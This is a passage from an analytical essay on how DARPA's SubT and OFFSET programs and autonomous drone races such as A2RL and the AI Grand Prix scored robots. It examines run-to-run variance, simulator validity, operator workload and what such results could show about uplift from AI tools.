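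CSIRO's final point shows how much depended on chance. One of its legged robots had fallen about 40 minutes into the run, out of radio range and with data it had not yet sent. In the last minutes, the supervisor steered a tracked robot through the cave until it was close enough to pick up the data and relay it. CSIRO scored the point with 25 seconds left. This tied the score at 23, and one more point would have won. Chung and other organizers later judged that a minute, a centimetre or one extra report separated CSIRO from first place. The centimetre seems to refer to a report that missed the 5-metre limit by about that much.

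If a team had an independent 23 in 40 chance of scoring each artifact, its score would typically vary by about 3 points from run to run, since √(40 × 0.575 × 0.425) is 3.1. Two equally good teams would then often finish 4 or 5 points apart. MARBLE finished third with 18 points, 5 behind the leaders, so even that gap is only modest evidence that the leaders were better. The true variation could be smaller, because some artifacts were probably easy for every team and others out of reach for all, or larger, because a team that loses one robot can miss several artifacts.

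The tie-break can't settle which of the leaders was better either, because it depends on the time of a single report from each team. A team that finds 22 artifacts in the first half hour and its 23rd in the 59th minute loses to a team that finds its 23rd in the 58th, however slow the second team was before then. The result does show that CERBERUS and CSIRO each found more than half the artifacts on that course on that day, and no other team did.

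Chung and colleagues (2023) also compared the teams on other measures and recalculated the scores with different limits on position error. Kottege and colleagues report that CSIRO had the most accurate map, the greatest coverage and the highest share of successful reports. CSIRO's researchers had an interest in these measures, and nobody had told the teams to optimize for them. Still, the comparison shows that the choice of metric could decide the order of two teams this close.

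DARPA also changed how it combined runs from event to event. According to the CERBERUS team's paper on the earlier events, *CERBERUS* (2022), each team had two runs on each course, and DARPA added up the best score from each course. Taking the best run rewards luck and variability. A team that scores 5 and 15 on a course beats a team that scores 12 twice, despite having a lower average.

| Event | Runs per team | How DARPA combined them | First place |
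|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel Circuit, 2019 | Two on each course | Best run on each course, added up | Explorer, 25 of 40 |
| Urban Circuit, 2020 | Two on each course | Best run on each course, added up | CoSTAR |
| Final, preliminary round, 2021 | Two of 30 minutes | Added up | CSIRO Data61, 15 points |
| Final, prize round, 2021 | One of 60 minutes | No combination | CERBERUS, 23 of 40, on the tie-break |

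The first two results come from IEEE Spectrum's *All of the Winners in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge Tunnel Circuit* and The Robot Report's *Team CoSTAR wins Urban Circuit of DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2020). Four rankings produced four different winners. New robots and different terrain must explain some of the change, but a strong team could also lose because of one bad hour. In *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), Team CoSTAR reports that its robots covered ground 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently in the final's preliminary runs as in the earlier circuits. In the prize run, deployment failures reduced the distance they covered and their score.

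### The Virtual Competition and its ranking

Alongside the physical contest, called the Systems Competition, DARPA ran a Virtual Competition with simulated robots in simulated tunnels and caves. Nine teams took part in the Virtual final. Each chose its robots from a shared library, so teams competing on software could pick from the same hardware. DARPA gave every model a price in credits, and a team could spend 1,000 credits and take at most five robots of one type. CSIRO had built a model of one of its tracked robots, which CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, a team from the Czech Technical University and Université Laval in Canada, used in its Virtual entry.

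Nobody operated the robots during a Virtual run. Each team submitted a single self-contained software package, and DARPA ran it on scenarios that it had not released. Each scenario had 20 artifacts and a cap of 25 reports. DARPA planned to run the package several times on each scenario to allow for chance. With *m* scenarios and *n* runs of each, the score was

event score = (1/*m*) × Σ over scenarios of (total of the *n* run scores ÷ *n*)

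If a team scores 12, 10 and 14 in three runs of one scenario and 4, 6 and 5 in three runs of another, its scenario averages are 12 and 5, and its event score is the average of those, 8.5. Each scenario counts equally, which avoids the problem with FLA's pooled success rates, where tasks that teams flew more often counted for more.

This design has clear advantages over the physical final for comparing software. No human supervisor could correct a bad decision, no team could buy better robots than another, and no title depended on one run. Its main drawback was that it was less realistic. DARPA simulated radio losses, battery life and collision damage, and gave each simulated robot its exact starting position, which physical teams had to work out from the markers at the gate.

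There is little evidence on whether the virtual and physical competitions ranked teams alike. According to DARPA's *SubT*, a summary of the program, four teams competed in both. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA SubT Challenge* lists the top three in the Virtual final as Dynamo, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB and Coordinated Robotics. Dynamo did not compete in the physical final, and the other two competed but did not finish in its top three.

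The apparent disagreement may partly reflect the different demands of the competitions. Kottege and colleagues describe how Coordinated Robotics, with only four months to prepare for the physical Urban Circuit, chose to steer its robots by remote control over a video link. The Virtual rules did not allow this. A team with strong software and little money for hardware would also do better in simulation. To test the simulator, DARPA would have needed to run the same software on a physical course and on a simulated copy of it, then compare the scores.

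### One score for a mixed team of robots

DARPA set no limit on the number, size or cost of the robots in the Systems Competition. *ArtPlanner* (2023) reports that all six DARPA-funded teams ended up with at least one legged robot. CERBERUS relied mainly on legged robots, of which it had four. CSIRO used two drones, two tracked robots and two legged ones, and CoSTAR used two drones, three wheeled robots and three legged ones. DARPA gave each of these teams a single score for all its robots, so you can't tell from 23 points how well the drones flew.

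The score also depends on things other than the robots' software. A camera fault disabled CoSTAR's artifact scoring during one preliminary run. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB reports in *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) that DARPA funded it for the final after its results in the earlier circuits, and that it spent the money on more capable hardware. So part of any improvement in its score could come from the funding.

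The score also depends on the human supervisor. In CSIRO's prize run, one tracked robot spent 66 percent of its time choosing its own tasks. The other spent 54 percent of its time going to points the supervisor had picked and another 17 percent under direct joystick control. Chung and colleagues concluded that supervisors made the missions possible but were also the main limitation, because one person could keep track of only so much. An uplift assessment built on the physical competition's rules would have to determine whether an AI model was helping people write the software or run the mission, since both could raise the score.

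Counting each robot's detections only partly solves the problem. In CSIRO's prize run, two or more robots detected the same object, real or false, at 16 places. If a drone and a walking robot both find a backpack, removing the drone would not lose the point, whichever of them reported it first. A drone that detects nothing could still help by mapping a cavern that a slower robot then skips. The drone's contribution is the team's score with it minus the score without it, and measuring that would take many runs of each. No team in the final had more than three scored runs.

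### What the drones contributed

Angela Maio, who led the Virtual Competition for DARPA, told Communications of the ACM that the obstacles in the final required teams to use drones, legged robots and wheeled robots together to complete all their tasks. CSIRO tied for the top score even though its drones made none of its detections in the prize run, which does not fit that claim well. However, no team completed every task.

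CSIRO's drones were 0.74 metres across, could fly for 20 minutes and needed passages at least 2 metres wide. The tracked robots carried them into the course. In the first preliminary run, the team brought one drone and never launched it. In the second, one drone thoroughly explored a small cavern, but a sheet of loose foam brought the other down soon after launch. The crew replaced its propellers and had it ready to fly again within an hour of its return to the pit.

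In the prize run, one tracked robot came off a mine rail and got stuck in a tunnel too low for a drone launch. The other could not fit through a low cave passage with a drone on its back. The supervisor drove it back to the small cavern, which the robots had already searched, and launched the drone there to get it out of the way. The drone hovered for the rest of its flight. Carrying the drone had forced a detour when the team was short of time, so it may have lowered CSIRO's score.

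CSIRO's drones had similar problems earlier. The previous model could fly for only about 8 minutes fully loaded, and it sometimes failed to take off because riding on the tracked robot had disturbed its magnetic sensors. Its replacement had burnt-out motor controllers, failed batteries and debris in the motors before the team got it working. At DARPA's practice event in 2019, one tunnel narrowed to less than 2 metres within 30 metres of the entrance and stopped the drone there, as the team reports in *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021).

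Other teams ran into the same limits. Biggie and colleagues (2023), from MARBLE, write that drones are exceptionally hard to use in tight underground spaces because their propellers disturb the air. Kottege and colleagues describe a Taiwanese team, NCTU, that brought blimps to the two circuits. Blimps can bump into walls without crashing and stay up far longer than drones, but these were too big for narrow passages, and air currents in the tunnels pushed them about. The team could not model how a blimp moves, so its attempt to train steering software in simulation failed.

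Apart from the blimps' results, these results tell us little about software for autonomous flight. Narrow passages, low ceilings, loose debris and a stuck carrier kept the drones on the ground or brought them down. The zero for CSIRO's drones in the prize run is therefore poor evidence of how well they could navigate and search. They detected artifacts in the preliminary round, where they had room to fly.

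## Staged swarm missions without a public score in DARPA's OFFSET program

DARPA published SubT's points, though they reveal little about drones. For OFFSET, which Timothy Chung also managed, the agency published mission types, places, dates and numbers of vehicles, but its announcements give no success rates, failure counts or results from repeated runs of the same mission. The teams' own papers provide some of the missing information, mainly on how hard one person has to work to supervise a swarm.

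### Six experiments and three planned missions

DARPA (2016) planned a field test about every six months, changing the size of the swarm, the mix of air and ground vehicles and the length of the mission. Two contractors, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, each assembled a fleet of small commercial vehicles and wrote the software and the interface for directing them. Smaller companies and universities supplied components. Chung's (2021) slide briefing, *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, set out the plan's three stages.

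| Mission | Duration | Area | Planned swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an urban objective | 15–30 minutes | About 2 city blocks | 50 |
| Conduct an urban raid | 1–2 hours | About 4 city blocks | 100 |
| Seize key urban terrain | 4–6 hours | About 8 city blocks | 250 |

The experiments only partly followed this plan. DARPA counts six, but one was an indoor trial in 2018 at the New York fire department's training site. The other five took place at military training sites. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a paper on the Northrop Grumman entry by Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), lists a further experiment that DARPA cancelled because of COVID-19. The last experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, gave each team up to 3.5 hours per run and used a smaller mock town than the previous one. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*,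 put the Fort Campbell site at roughly 100,000 square metres and the previous site, in Washington state, at 200,000.

Every experiment had a new site, and the teams kept changing their vehicles and software. Even if DARPA had published success rates, they would have been as hard to compare as FLA's.

### What the organizers recorded

A Navy research centre ran the experiments for DARPA. Its staff put printed square tags on and inside buildings to represent items to find or hazards to avoid (DARPA, 2020, on the third experiment). Chung's slides list 811 different tags for the fourth experiment, and Taranta and colleagues count 1,901 for the last. Some tags came with a small computer that could disable a passing robot over Bluetooth. In the last experiment, a disabled drone flew back to the launch area and stayed out of play until a mobile "medic" revived it.

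The organizers had detailed records. Chung's slides mention software to capture "real-time assessments" of the swarm, and DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020) reports that the organizers gave the teams data and analysis after each run.

One piece of this data is public, a chart by Taranta and colleagues of the tags that 100 vehicles detected in the first hour and a half of a run at Fort Campbell. After about 20 minutes, the swarm had detected 600 of the site's 1,901 tags, or 32 percent. That is the closest thing OFFSET has to a SubT score, but it is much weaker evidence. Some of the tags only labelled buildings, and others may have been in rooms that no vehicle could enter. A tag is designed for a camera to read and carries its own identity, so detecting one is far easier than recognizing a backpack in a dark tunnel. The researchers call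 the run representative, but the chart covers only that run.

### Vehicles planned, brought and deployed

DARPA's goal was 250 vehicles. Steinquest (2021) reports in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* that researchers deployed over 100 robots in the demonstration on 16 November. The figures below are for the final experiment.

| | Vehicles | What the number counts |
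|---|---|---|
| DARPA's aim | 250 | One swarm |
| Raytheon BBN's fleet | 183 | 139 drones and 44 ground robots; the team had intended at least 250 |
| Raytheon BBN on 16 November | 74 | Different vehicles deployed during one shift, out of 91 set out |
| Northrop Grumman's fleet | 274 | Everything the team brought |
| Northrop Grumman's largest run | 174 | In use at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground |
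| Both teams together | Over 300 | DARPA's total for joint operations |

Neither team reports using 250 physical vehicles at once. Northrop Grumman's largest run used 174, which is still a large number for one operator, though more than half were ground vehicles. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives a total of over 300, but that figure combines two fleets with separate operators.

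DARPA kept the launch area small so that the teams would have to work out how to get a swarm off the ground. Before the event, Brown and Adams calculated that 206 vehicles would fit in the expected area at the team's minimum safe distances, which had to allow for GPS errors of up to 5 metres. The team was planning for 240. Raytheon BBN's drones relied on GPS outdoors, so the number that flew is not evidence about GPS-denied flight.

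The teams also added virtual vehicles, which existed only in software but responded to the operator's commands like real ones. Virtual drones take up no launch space and never get in the way of physical ones, so any claim about how many vehicles one person controlled needs to state how many were physical.

### What a demonstration can establish

A demonstration shows that a system did something at least once under the conditions of the day, while a measurement lets someone estimate how often the system would do it again or whether another system would do it better. The Pentagon's test office describes DARPA's OFFSET program as "structured to demonstrate its technologies through frequent live experiments". But in 2016, Chung had also promised to evaluate swarm tactics for effectiveness and pass on the best.

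The difference is large when a system is unreliable. If a system succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts and the team makes *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A system that works one time in ten has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A video of that success would look the same as one of a system that works nine times in ten.

Taranta and colleagues ask whether a single operator can command more than 150 vehicles. One successful demonstration is enough to show that this is possible, but it doesn't show how well the vehicles did their jobs. The mission at Fort Campbell had four phases, and the Northrop Grumman team took part mainly in the first, deploying the swarm and gathering information. The later phases involved entering buildings, and the team's ground robots could not position themselves accurately enough to do that.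 The team attributes most failed tasks to vehicles that could not locate themselves or navigate, and mentions occasional collisions, but gives no count of either.

### One person and a hundred robots

The operator's workload is the part of OFFSET that researchers measured most directly. A common way to estimate how many robots one person can handle is fan-out, which Taranta and colleagues take from earlier research:

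fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below a set minimum, and interaction time is how long each instruction takes. If an operator spends 5 seconds on each robot in turn, every robot would have to manage alone for 865 seconds (more than 14 minutes) to reach a fan-out of 174. Many of the drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. Operators instead instructed groups of drones. In one run, the Northrop Grumman operator sent out every available vehicle with nine commands. The formula also depends on the minimum for acceptable performance, because without one an operator could ignore any number of robots and still be counted as controlling them.

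In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commander who directed Raytheon BBN's swarm through a virtual reality headset during the final experiment. Adams said in an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that at every experiment she had asked the commander to rate workload, stress or fatigue every 10 minutes. For the last one, the team added body sensors, and she collected data for about 10 days, with over 100 vehicles deployed at once. An algorithm estimated five components of workload and combined them into an overall figure, which the researchers compared with a threshold for overload.

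The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. Adams said the overloads lasted three to five minutes and typically came under high stress, such as on a day when gusts reached 29 miles per hour. Workload rose while the commander prepared a command and fell once it was sent. The researchers report that the commander still completed the missions, and they conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots in the real world.

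How reassuring that is depends on the total time in overload. In a three-hour mission, four overloads of 4 minutes add up to 16 minutes, or 9 percent of the time, while fifteen add up to an hour. An assessor would want this share for each mission, along with a record of what the swarm achieved during the overloads. Low workload can also be a bad sign. Taranta and colleagues write that when hardware failed or the software could not cope, their operator had no new work to give and vehicles sat idle.

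The study's main limit is that the number of vehicles, the weather and the mission events all changed from day to day, so it can't show how workload grows with swarm size. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, a 2026 study, examines that question. The commander also belonged to the team that built the system, and Adams had helped develop the interface. A newcomer might become overloaded sooner or stay overloaded longer. Adams called the work a first step and not "a final solution", according to Oregon State University.

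The "one operator" description also leaves out many people. At Fort Campbell, Northrop Grumman had a commander who made the decisions, an operator who entered them, an engineer who monitored the vehicles and an officer in charge of field operations. Eight or nine support staff and a network engineer assisted them. That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about 13 vehicles per person. Using a single operator is still an achievement, because the other staff were not steering. But Raytheon BBN had one person both make the decisions and issue the commands, so the two teams' operators did different jobs.

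### One usable shift

Brown and Adams studied how often Raytheon BBN's drones blocked each other's paths, but they could use the logs of only one shift from the final experiment, on 16 November. Early shifts were short system checks, and some later ones tested other groups' equipment while the main drones stayed on the ground. On 17 November, wind disrupted operations. In the remaining shifts, both teams flew together, and their vehicles were hard to separate in the logs. Nobody had told the team about the joint flights in advance, so it hadn't adapted its logging. Flying two swarms at once made for a stronger demonstration, but it left the researchers unable to use most of their data.

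Brown and Adams still concluded from the shift they kept that total time blocked measures congestion better than the number of times a drone finds its path blocked. In simulations before the event, the number of blocks was often lowest when congestion was worst. A drone stuck over the launch area for ten minutes counts as one block, while a drone that gets moving and meets five brief obstructions counts as five. A count of drone failures could mislead in the same way, because a drone that crashes at takeoff cannot fail again.

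They also compared the real shift with 20 simulated runs of the same opening plan, the kind of check that DARPA lacked for SubT's simulator. The timing of blockages matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation for their lengths was 0.996, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because most blockages in both cases lasted under 30 seconds, and two charts with one tall bar in the same place correlate strongly even if the other bars differ. The simulation left out the hazards and the commander's later instructions. At one heavily defended building, simulated drones crowded together, while the real ones had no blockages because the hazards had disabled them first.

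### Whether a score would have spoiled the missions

There is a good case for staged missions. A lone drone on a race course does not have to share a launch area, continue after a battery change or wait for a supervisor who is busy with 90 other drones. OFFSET's missions lasted hours, and running everything together caused the problems that held the teams back. A fixed score could also have narrowed the work. If DARPA had paid for tags found, the teams might have sent every drone to read tags and neglected the harder parts of the mission. DARPA wanted to develop military technology with two contractors and had no prize to award, so OFFSET had less need for a ranking than SubT did.

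A realistic test can still produce a score. SubT, like OFFSET, tested whole teams under a human supervisor, and it produced a number that outsiders could check and argue about. OFFSET's organizers already logged tag detections, so they could have had both teams attempt the same layout separately and published how many tags each found in a fixed period, how many vehicles it lost and how many people it used. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell whether Northrop Grumman's 174 vehicles did more than Raytheon BBN's 74, or whether either system improved between the fourth experiment and the last.

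The developers also ran the missions themselves. Scott Ponsor, a DARPA contractor, told Steinquest that a trained soldier would command the swarm at the next event, an Army exercise at Fort Benning, and then assess the technology. That would test whether someone who had not built the system could use it.

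## Race times on identical drones, from AlphaPilot to A2RL

Drone races exist to produce finishing times, so they have the public score that OFFSET lacked. A time also needs less interpretation than SubT's points, because every drone flies through the same gates and nobody has to judge how well it did along the way. But only finished runs have times, and organizers often count only a team's best one. Race results are therefore good evidence of how fast a team's software can fly but weak evidence of how often it finishes the course.

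### What a race clock measures

At the 2025 A2RL championship in Abu Dhabi, teams had to fly two laps of a course with 11 square gates, each 1.5 metres wide on the inside, in a hall of 100 by 30 metres. According to Bahnam and colleagues, whose Delft team won the time trial, the clock started when a drone first passed Gate 1 and stopped when it passed Gate 11 for the second time, so takeoff, landing and any time spent finding Gate 1 didn't count.

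The organizers timed the knockout races with a radio system that picks up the signal from each drone's video transmitter, while Delft timed its own flights by the drone's onboard estimate of its position. Delft's best time by its own method was 16.56 seconds. The nearest official time is 16.59 seconds, from a knockout race against a human pilot. Bahnam and colleagues attribute such small differences to the two timing methods. The drone covers about 60 centimetres in 0.03 seconds, so the choice of method would matter only if two teams finished within a few hundredths of a second of each other.

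*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025), which describes the entry from the Korean university KAIST, gives the track length as 170 metres. At that length, two laps in 16.56 seconds is an average of 20.5 metres per second, or 74 kilometres per hour. The true average is slightly lower because the timing left out the final stretch from Gate 11 back to Gate 1.

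In the 2025 time trial, each team had 15 minutes alone on the course and its fastest time counted. A team could therefore expect a better result from more attempts, even with the same software. Suppose a drone's times follow a bell curve with an average of 18 seconds and a standard deviation of half a second. Its best time will be about 17.4 seconds on average after five finished runs and 17.1 after twenty. A team that swaps batteries or fetches drones more quickly can fit in more runs, so it will look faster. An assessor could remove this effect by fixing the number of attempts and reporting the median time as well as the best.

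Under a fastest-time rule, a team that fails to finish a run loses only the minutes the run took. The rule also gives no credit for partial progress, so a drone that passes 21 gates and hits the 22nd gets the same result as one that crashes on takeoff. Knockout races need another way to pick a winner if both drones fail, as happened in the 2025 final between Delft's drone and a human pilot, which has no finishing time for either side.

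### AlphaPilot's four races

AlphaPilot was the first large test of this format, with four races in 2019 and a $1 million prize. The top teams from an earlier challenge qualified for the races. UCF's *Drone Racing League* (2019), an announcement for the October race, listed nine teams. The drones had to fly without GPS, a data link or human intervention.

Technical.ly's *Autonomous drone racing puts AI behind the controllers* (2019) describes drones at the third race, in Baltimore, that took off inside a netted course, navigated obstacles and crash landed. Crashes matter to an assessor because a table of winning times leaves those runs out.

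Bahnam and colleagues report that the winner, also from Delft, averaged 6.8 metres per second and peaked at 9.2. The runner-up, from the University of Zurich, reached 8 metres per second. Press accounts put the winning run at about 12 seconds, which implies a course of roughly 80 metres at the winner's average speed. The two teams' speeds are comparable because both flew the same type of drone in the same contest.

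Comparisons between contests are much weaker. Earlier races took place alongside IROS, an academic robotics conference. Bahnam and colleagues list top speeds there of 0.6 metres per second in 2016, 0.7 in 2017, 2.0 in 2018 and 2.5 in 2019. Also in 2019, the AlphaPilot winner's average speed was more than two and a half times the top speed at IROS. Builders did not improve that much within months, so most of the gap must come from differences in the drones, the courses and the teams that a large prize attracted. A graph of winning speeds by year would make these differences look like progress in software.

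### One camera and one motion sensor

Azhari and colleagues call the 2025 A2RL championship the first major autonomous drone race since AlphaPilot, five years earlier. The organizers gave teams a ready-made drone of about 960 grams with a single forward-facing camera and a cheap inertial measurement unit. Human racing pilots also fly by a single camera, and Azhari and colleagues say the organizers intended the resemblance. The only hardware setting teams could change was the camera's angle. KAIST tilted it 15 degrees for the qualifying rounds and about 45 degrees for the final event, because its drone flew faster by then.

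The drones were more standardized than in FLA, where teams chose their own sensors, but they still weren't identical. The camera sat on a flexible mount, so its angle shifted after a crash or a repair. The Delft team then flew a lap with one of its safer controllers and used the images to recalculate the angle. It also reports that its software could still work when half the images were corrupted. A team that couldn't diagnose such faults would have scored worse with equally good racing software. To separate skill at diagnosing faults from skill at writing racing software, an assessor could log hardware faults and give a team a repeat run when one occurs.

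Teams had a map of the gates and practised on site, although the organizers didn't let them measure the track precisely. KAIST's software worked out the drone's path before the race. The score measures how well builders could tune their software to one known layout in the time available, not how the same software would do on a new one.

The final ranking also didn't show how large the differences were. KAIST came third with a top speed of 43.2 kilometres per hour, or 12 metres per second. Even at that speed throughout, the two laps would take about 27 seconds, so KAIST's time must have been at least 10 seconds slower than Delft's. A ranking is enough to award places, but an assessor looking for the effect of an AI model would need the times.

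### The fast controller and the safe one

Delft brought six controllers to the race, M16, M17, M18, M19, M22 and M23, each a different version of the small neural network that steers its drone. The number in each name is the controller's fastest time for the two laps in real flight, in seconds, rounded down. The team found that the more aggressive controllers were faster but less reliable. M23 was the most reliable, succeeding in 38 of 43 flights (88.4 percent).

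Bahnam and colleagues say that most of the mishaps came from development work or hardware. Excluding those would raise that rate, but an assessor would have to decide which failures to exclude, ideally before seeing them. The team also flew its safer controllers straight after repairs, when the camera angle could be wrong, so M23 may have flown in worse conditions than the faster controllers did.

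The success rate also depends on the length of the race. Two laps meant 22 gate passes. If the risk was the same at each gate, a success rate of 88.4 percent implies a 99.4 percent chance of getting through any one gate, and the same controller would finish 78 percent of four-lap runs. Distance made FLA's longer courses harder in the same way, so a finishing rate from one race doesn't apply to a race with more gates.

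The scoring rule determines whether a team should fly the fast controller. Suppose a fast controller finishes 30 percent of its runs (a figure invented for illustration) in 16.6 seconds, and a safe one finishes 88 percent in 24 seconds. If each attempt and reset takes a little over two minutes, a team can fit six attempts into a 15-minute trial. The fast controller then has an 88 percent chance of finishing at least once, so a team that already has a safe time on the board should use it. In a race with only one attempt, it would fail 70 percent of the time.

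Someone who needs the drone to arrive would choose differently. If a run takes *t* seconds, succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure costs *c* seconds before the next attempt, then

expected time to a finished run = *t* + *c* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If each failure adds 120 seconds, the fast controller needs 16.6 + 280 seconds, or about five minutes, and the safe one needs 24 + 16, or about 40 seconds, so the ranking reverses. This formula assumes that the drone can try again, which is reasonable in a racing hall with nets and spare parts. If a crash destroyed the only drone, *c* would have no sensible value and the success rate would matter most.

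M23, Delft's slowest controller, would probably still have beaten KAIST's time in the 2025 trial. One builder's controllers trade speed against reliability, but a better builder can be both faster and more reliable than a weaker one. An assessor therefore needs to measure both speed and reliability to tell a gain in skill from a decision to take more risk. If the group with an AI model posts faster times and crashes more, the model may only have led its builders to take more risk.

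### Simulated times and simulated crashes

Bahnam and colleagues also flew each controller 100 times in their simulator, randomly changing the drone's properties, such as motor strength, by up to 30 percent for each flight. On average, the simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates did not match as well. All the controllers succeeded in roughly 90 percent of their simulated flights, and M16, the fastest, succeeded in 94 percent.

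The trade-off the team saw in the hall almost disappeared in the simulator. Anyone choosing a controller from the simulated results alone would have picked M16 as both the fastest and one of the safest. The researchers explain that the simulator doesn't accurately model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images, and these errors caused some of the real crashes.

The explanation also accounts for the good match in times. If a drone finishes, its position estimate was good enough, and its time depends mostly on thrust, weight and drag, which the simulator models well. Crashes often start with a blurred or corrupted image, and simulating them would require realistic images at racing speed, including the faults of a particular camera.

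So a simulator can be a fair test of speed but a poor test of reliability. This evidence comes from one team, one drone and one course, and Delft had tuned its simulator to that drone. A simulator that nobody had fitted to real flight data might predict times badly too. The result is still a reason to doubt success rates from tests run only in simulation, such as Anthropic's in September 2026.

### The drag race and the four-drone race

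The 2025 championship had two more events for autonomous drones. The drag race was an 83-metre straight with four gates, where drones could choose between two gates in the middle. Delft won, and KAIST came second at over 59 kilometres per hour. That is more than a third above KAIST's top speed in the time trial, which shows how much turns add to a lap time. FLA's headline speed of 20 metres per second also depended partly on open ground. A drag race is a fair measure of top speed because everybody knows the course is straight, but it tests little of the software that finds a route.

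The organizers held the multi-drone race only once, with four drones flying at the same time. KAIST came second. Delft's drone, the fastest in the time trial, came third because it had no software for avoiding other drones, although it flew more than twice as fast as the slowest. One race is little evidence about which of the two teams would usually win, since a single collision can change the whole order.

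Delft did better in January 2026. According to the organizers' press release, its team, MAVLAB, won the Gold multi-drone race, and a team called FLYBY won the separate Silver race. The organizers credit MAVLAB with "strong multi-agent planning and consistency under pressure". The win alone can't establish that, because a drone that leads from the first gate may never meet another one and could then win without avoidance software.

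Racing several drones together, unlike running solo time trials, also causes a statistical problem for an uplift assessment. A randomized comparison requires that one builder's score not depend on which other builders have the AI model. In a shared race it does, because one drone can knock out another. If the model helped one builder write software that made a drone faster but crashed it into others, the other builders' scores would fall and the model's apparent benefit would grow.

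### Why the 2026 times are not a faster 2025

The two fastest teams at the 2026 championship reportedly recorded times of 12.032 and 12.832 seconds. The faster time is more than a quarter below Delft's 16.56 seconds from nine months earlier, but the two are comparable only if the drones flew the same number of laps of a similar course and the clock started and stopped at the same gates.

That is unlikely. Two laps of the 2025 course in 12.032 seconds would need an average speed of about 27 metres per second, or 97 kilometres per hour. Delft's drone reached a top speed of about 100 kilometres per hour there in 2025. The 2026 winner would have had to average nearly that speed over the whole course, including the turn where the drone flies through an upper gate and then dives back through a lower one. A much more powerful new drone might manage it, but a shorter course or a single lap is a simpler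 explanation.

If the 12-second time in 2026 was for one lap of a course as long as the 2025 one, the average speed would be 14 metres per second, well below Delft's 20.5. Depending on the number of laps, the time could mean a large improvement or a large decline. The prize pool also fell, from $1 million in 2025, according to Drone Champions League's *Autonomous Drone Championship and Falcon Cup Finals*, to $600,000 in 2026, according to the organizers' press release. The smaller pool may have affected who entered.

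The 0.8-second gap between the two teams in 2026 is a more reliable figure because they flew at the same event. It also suggests a much closer contest than in 2025, when the third-placed team was at least 10 seconds behind.

As with FLA, results from different events would be comparable if every team flew one unchanged reference course once a year with the previous season's drone. Without those flights, the only safe comparison is between teams at the same event.

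### The AI Grand Prix

The newest contest with identical drones is the AI Grand Prix, which the US defence company Anduril founded. The Drone Champions League runs the races and Neros supplies the drones. Individuals or teams of up to eight could enter for free and compete for a share of $500,000 and a possible job at Anduril. The first season had three stages in 2026.

| Stage | Course | Attempts | Could teams practise on the course? |
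|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual qualifiers | Simulated, in two rounds of rising difficulty | Any number during the qualifying window | Yes, they downloaded it |
| Physical qualifier, California, September | Gates in a warehouse, two laps | Four drones per team | Yes, on site, before and during the races |
| Final, Ohio, planned for November | Indoors, drones racing head to head | Not stated in the rules | Yes, finalists train on it beforehand |

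The AI Grand Prix FAQ describes the virtual stage as a time trial in which everyone flew the same course and only runs through all the gates counted. The first round had a few highlighted gates in plain surroundings, and the second used a 3D scan of a real place. Neither round had wind. Teams had the course on their own computers for weeks, so they could adjust their software to it as often as they liked. SubT's Virtual Competition was stricter because DARPA ran each team's software on scenarios the team had never seen.

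*Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* (Troha, 2026) describes a Georgia Tech team that placed seventh of about 3,000 with a lap of about 17 seconds in the second round. The team, mostly doctoral students in robotics, had started in June and worked on weekends. They avoided reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because they expected more traditional methods to transfer better to a real drone. A ranking by virtual time can't show whether they were right, because a method that exploits quirks of the simulator would score just as well even if it failed on a real drone.

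*Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, Brejlová's Czech report on the contest, gives 3,000 as the number of teams that registered. Registration was free, so many of those teams may never have completed a lap. The share of starters that completed one would be a better measure of how hard the task is for ordinary builders than the top ten times.

According to Brejlová, 15 teams qualified for California through the virtual rounds, and ten of them advanced to the final. Each team had four drones and was out if it lost them all. Teams could use spare parts to repair a drone but not to build a new one. They didn't know the exact positions of the gates in advance. A team from Kazakhstan sent its drone off at full speed, and it hit the frame of the first gate. The Czech team, Remānguys, had its drone find one gate and fly carefully through it before looking for the next. The team finished ninth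 with two of its four drones left.

Six teams placed below this slow drone, probably because several of them had no complete run. Because two-thirds of the field advanced, finishing the course mattered more than speed. The limit on drones strengthened the incentive to finish because it penalized crashes in a way that A2RL's 15-minute trial did not. A team that wrecks a drone in one run out of five can expect about 20 runs from four drones, while a team that wrecks one in every two runs can expect eight. An assessor could also limit the number of drones, which would make builders weigh reliability without the assessor having to choose a penalty in seconds.

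The contest could also test a simulator's rankings, because the same teams flew in both stages. If the organizers published both sets of times, anyone could check whether the best teams in simulation were also the best in the warehouse. The answer would still be uncertain, because the 15 teams were all near the top of the virtual ranking, and small differences between similar scores predict little. A fairer test would also fly the software of some teams that did badly in simulation. Some teams might also have no virtual time to compare, because AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules* gave teams sponsored by the founding partners an automatic place in the physical qualifier.

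Drone Champions League announced that the final will be a live head-to-head race in Columbus, Ohio. Finalists can refine their software on the final course before race day, so the result will again reflect how well they tuned it to a known layout.

### Written disclosure of AI tools

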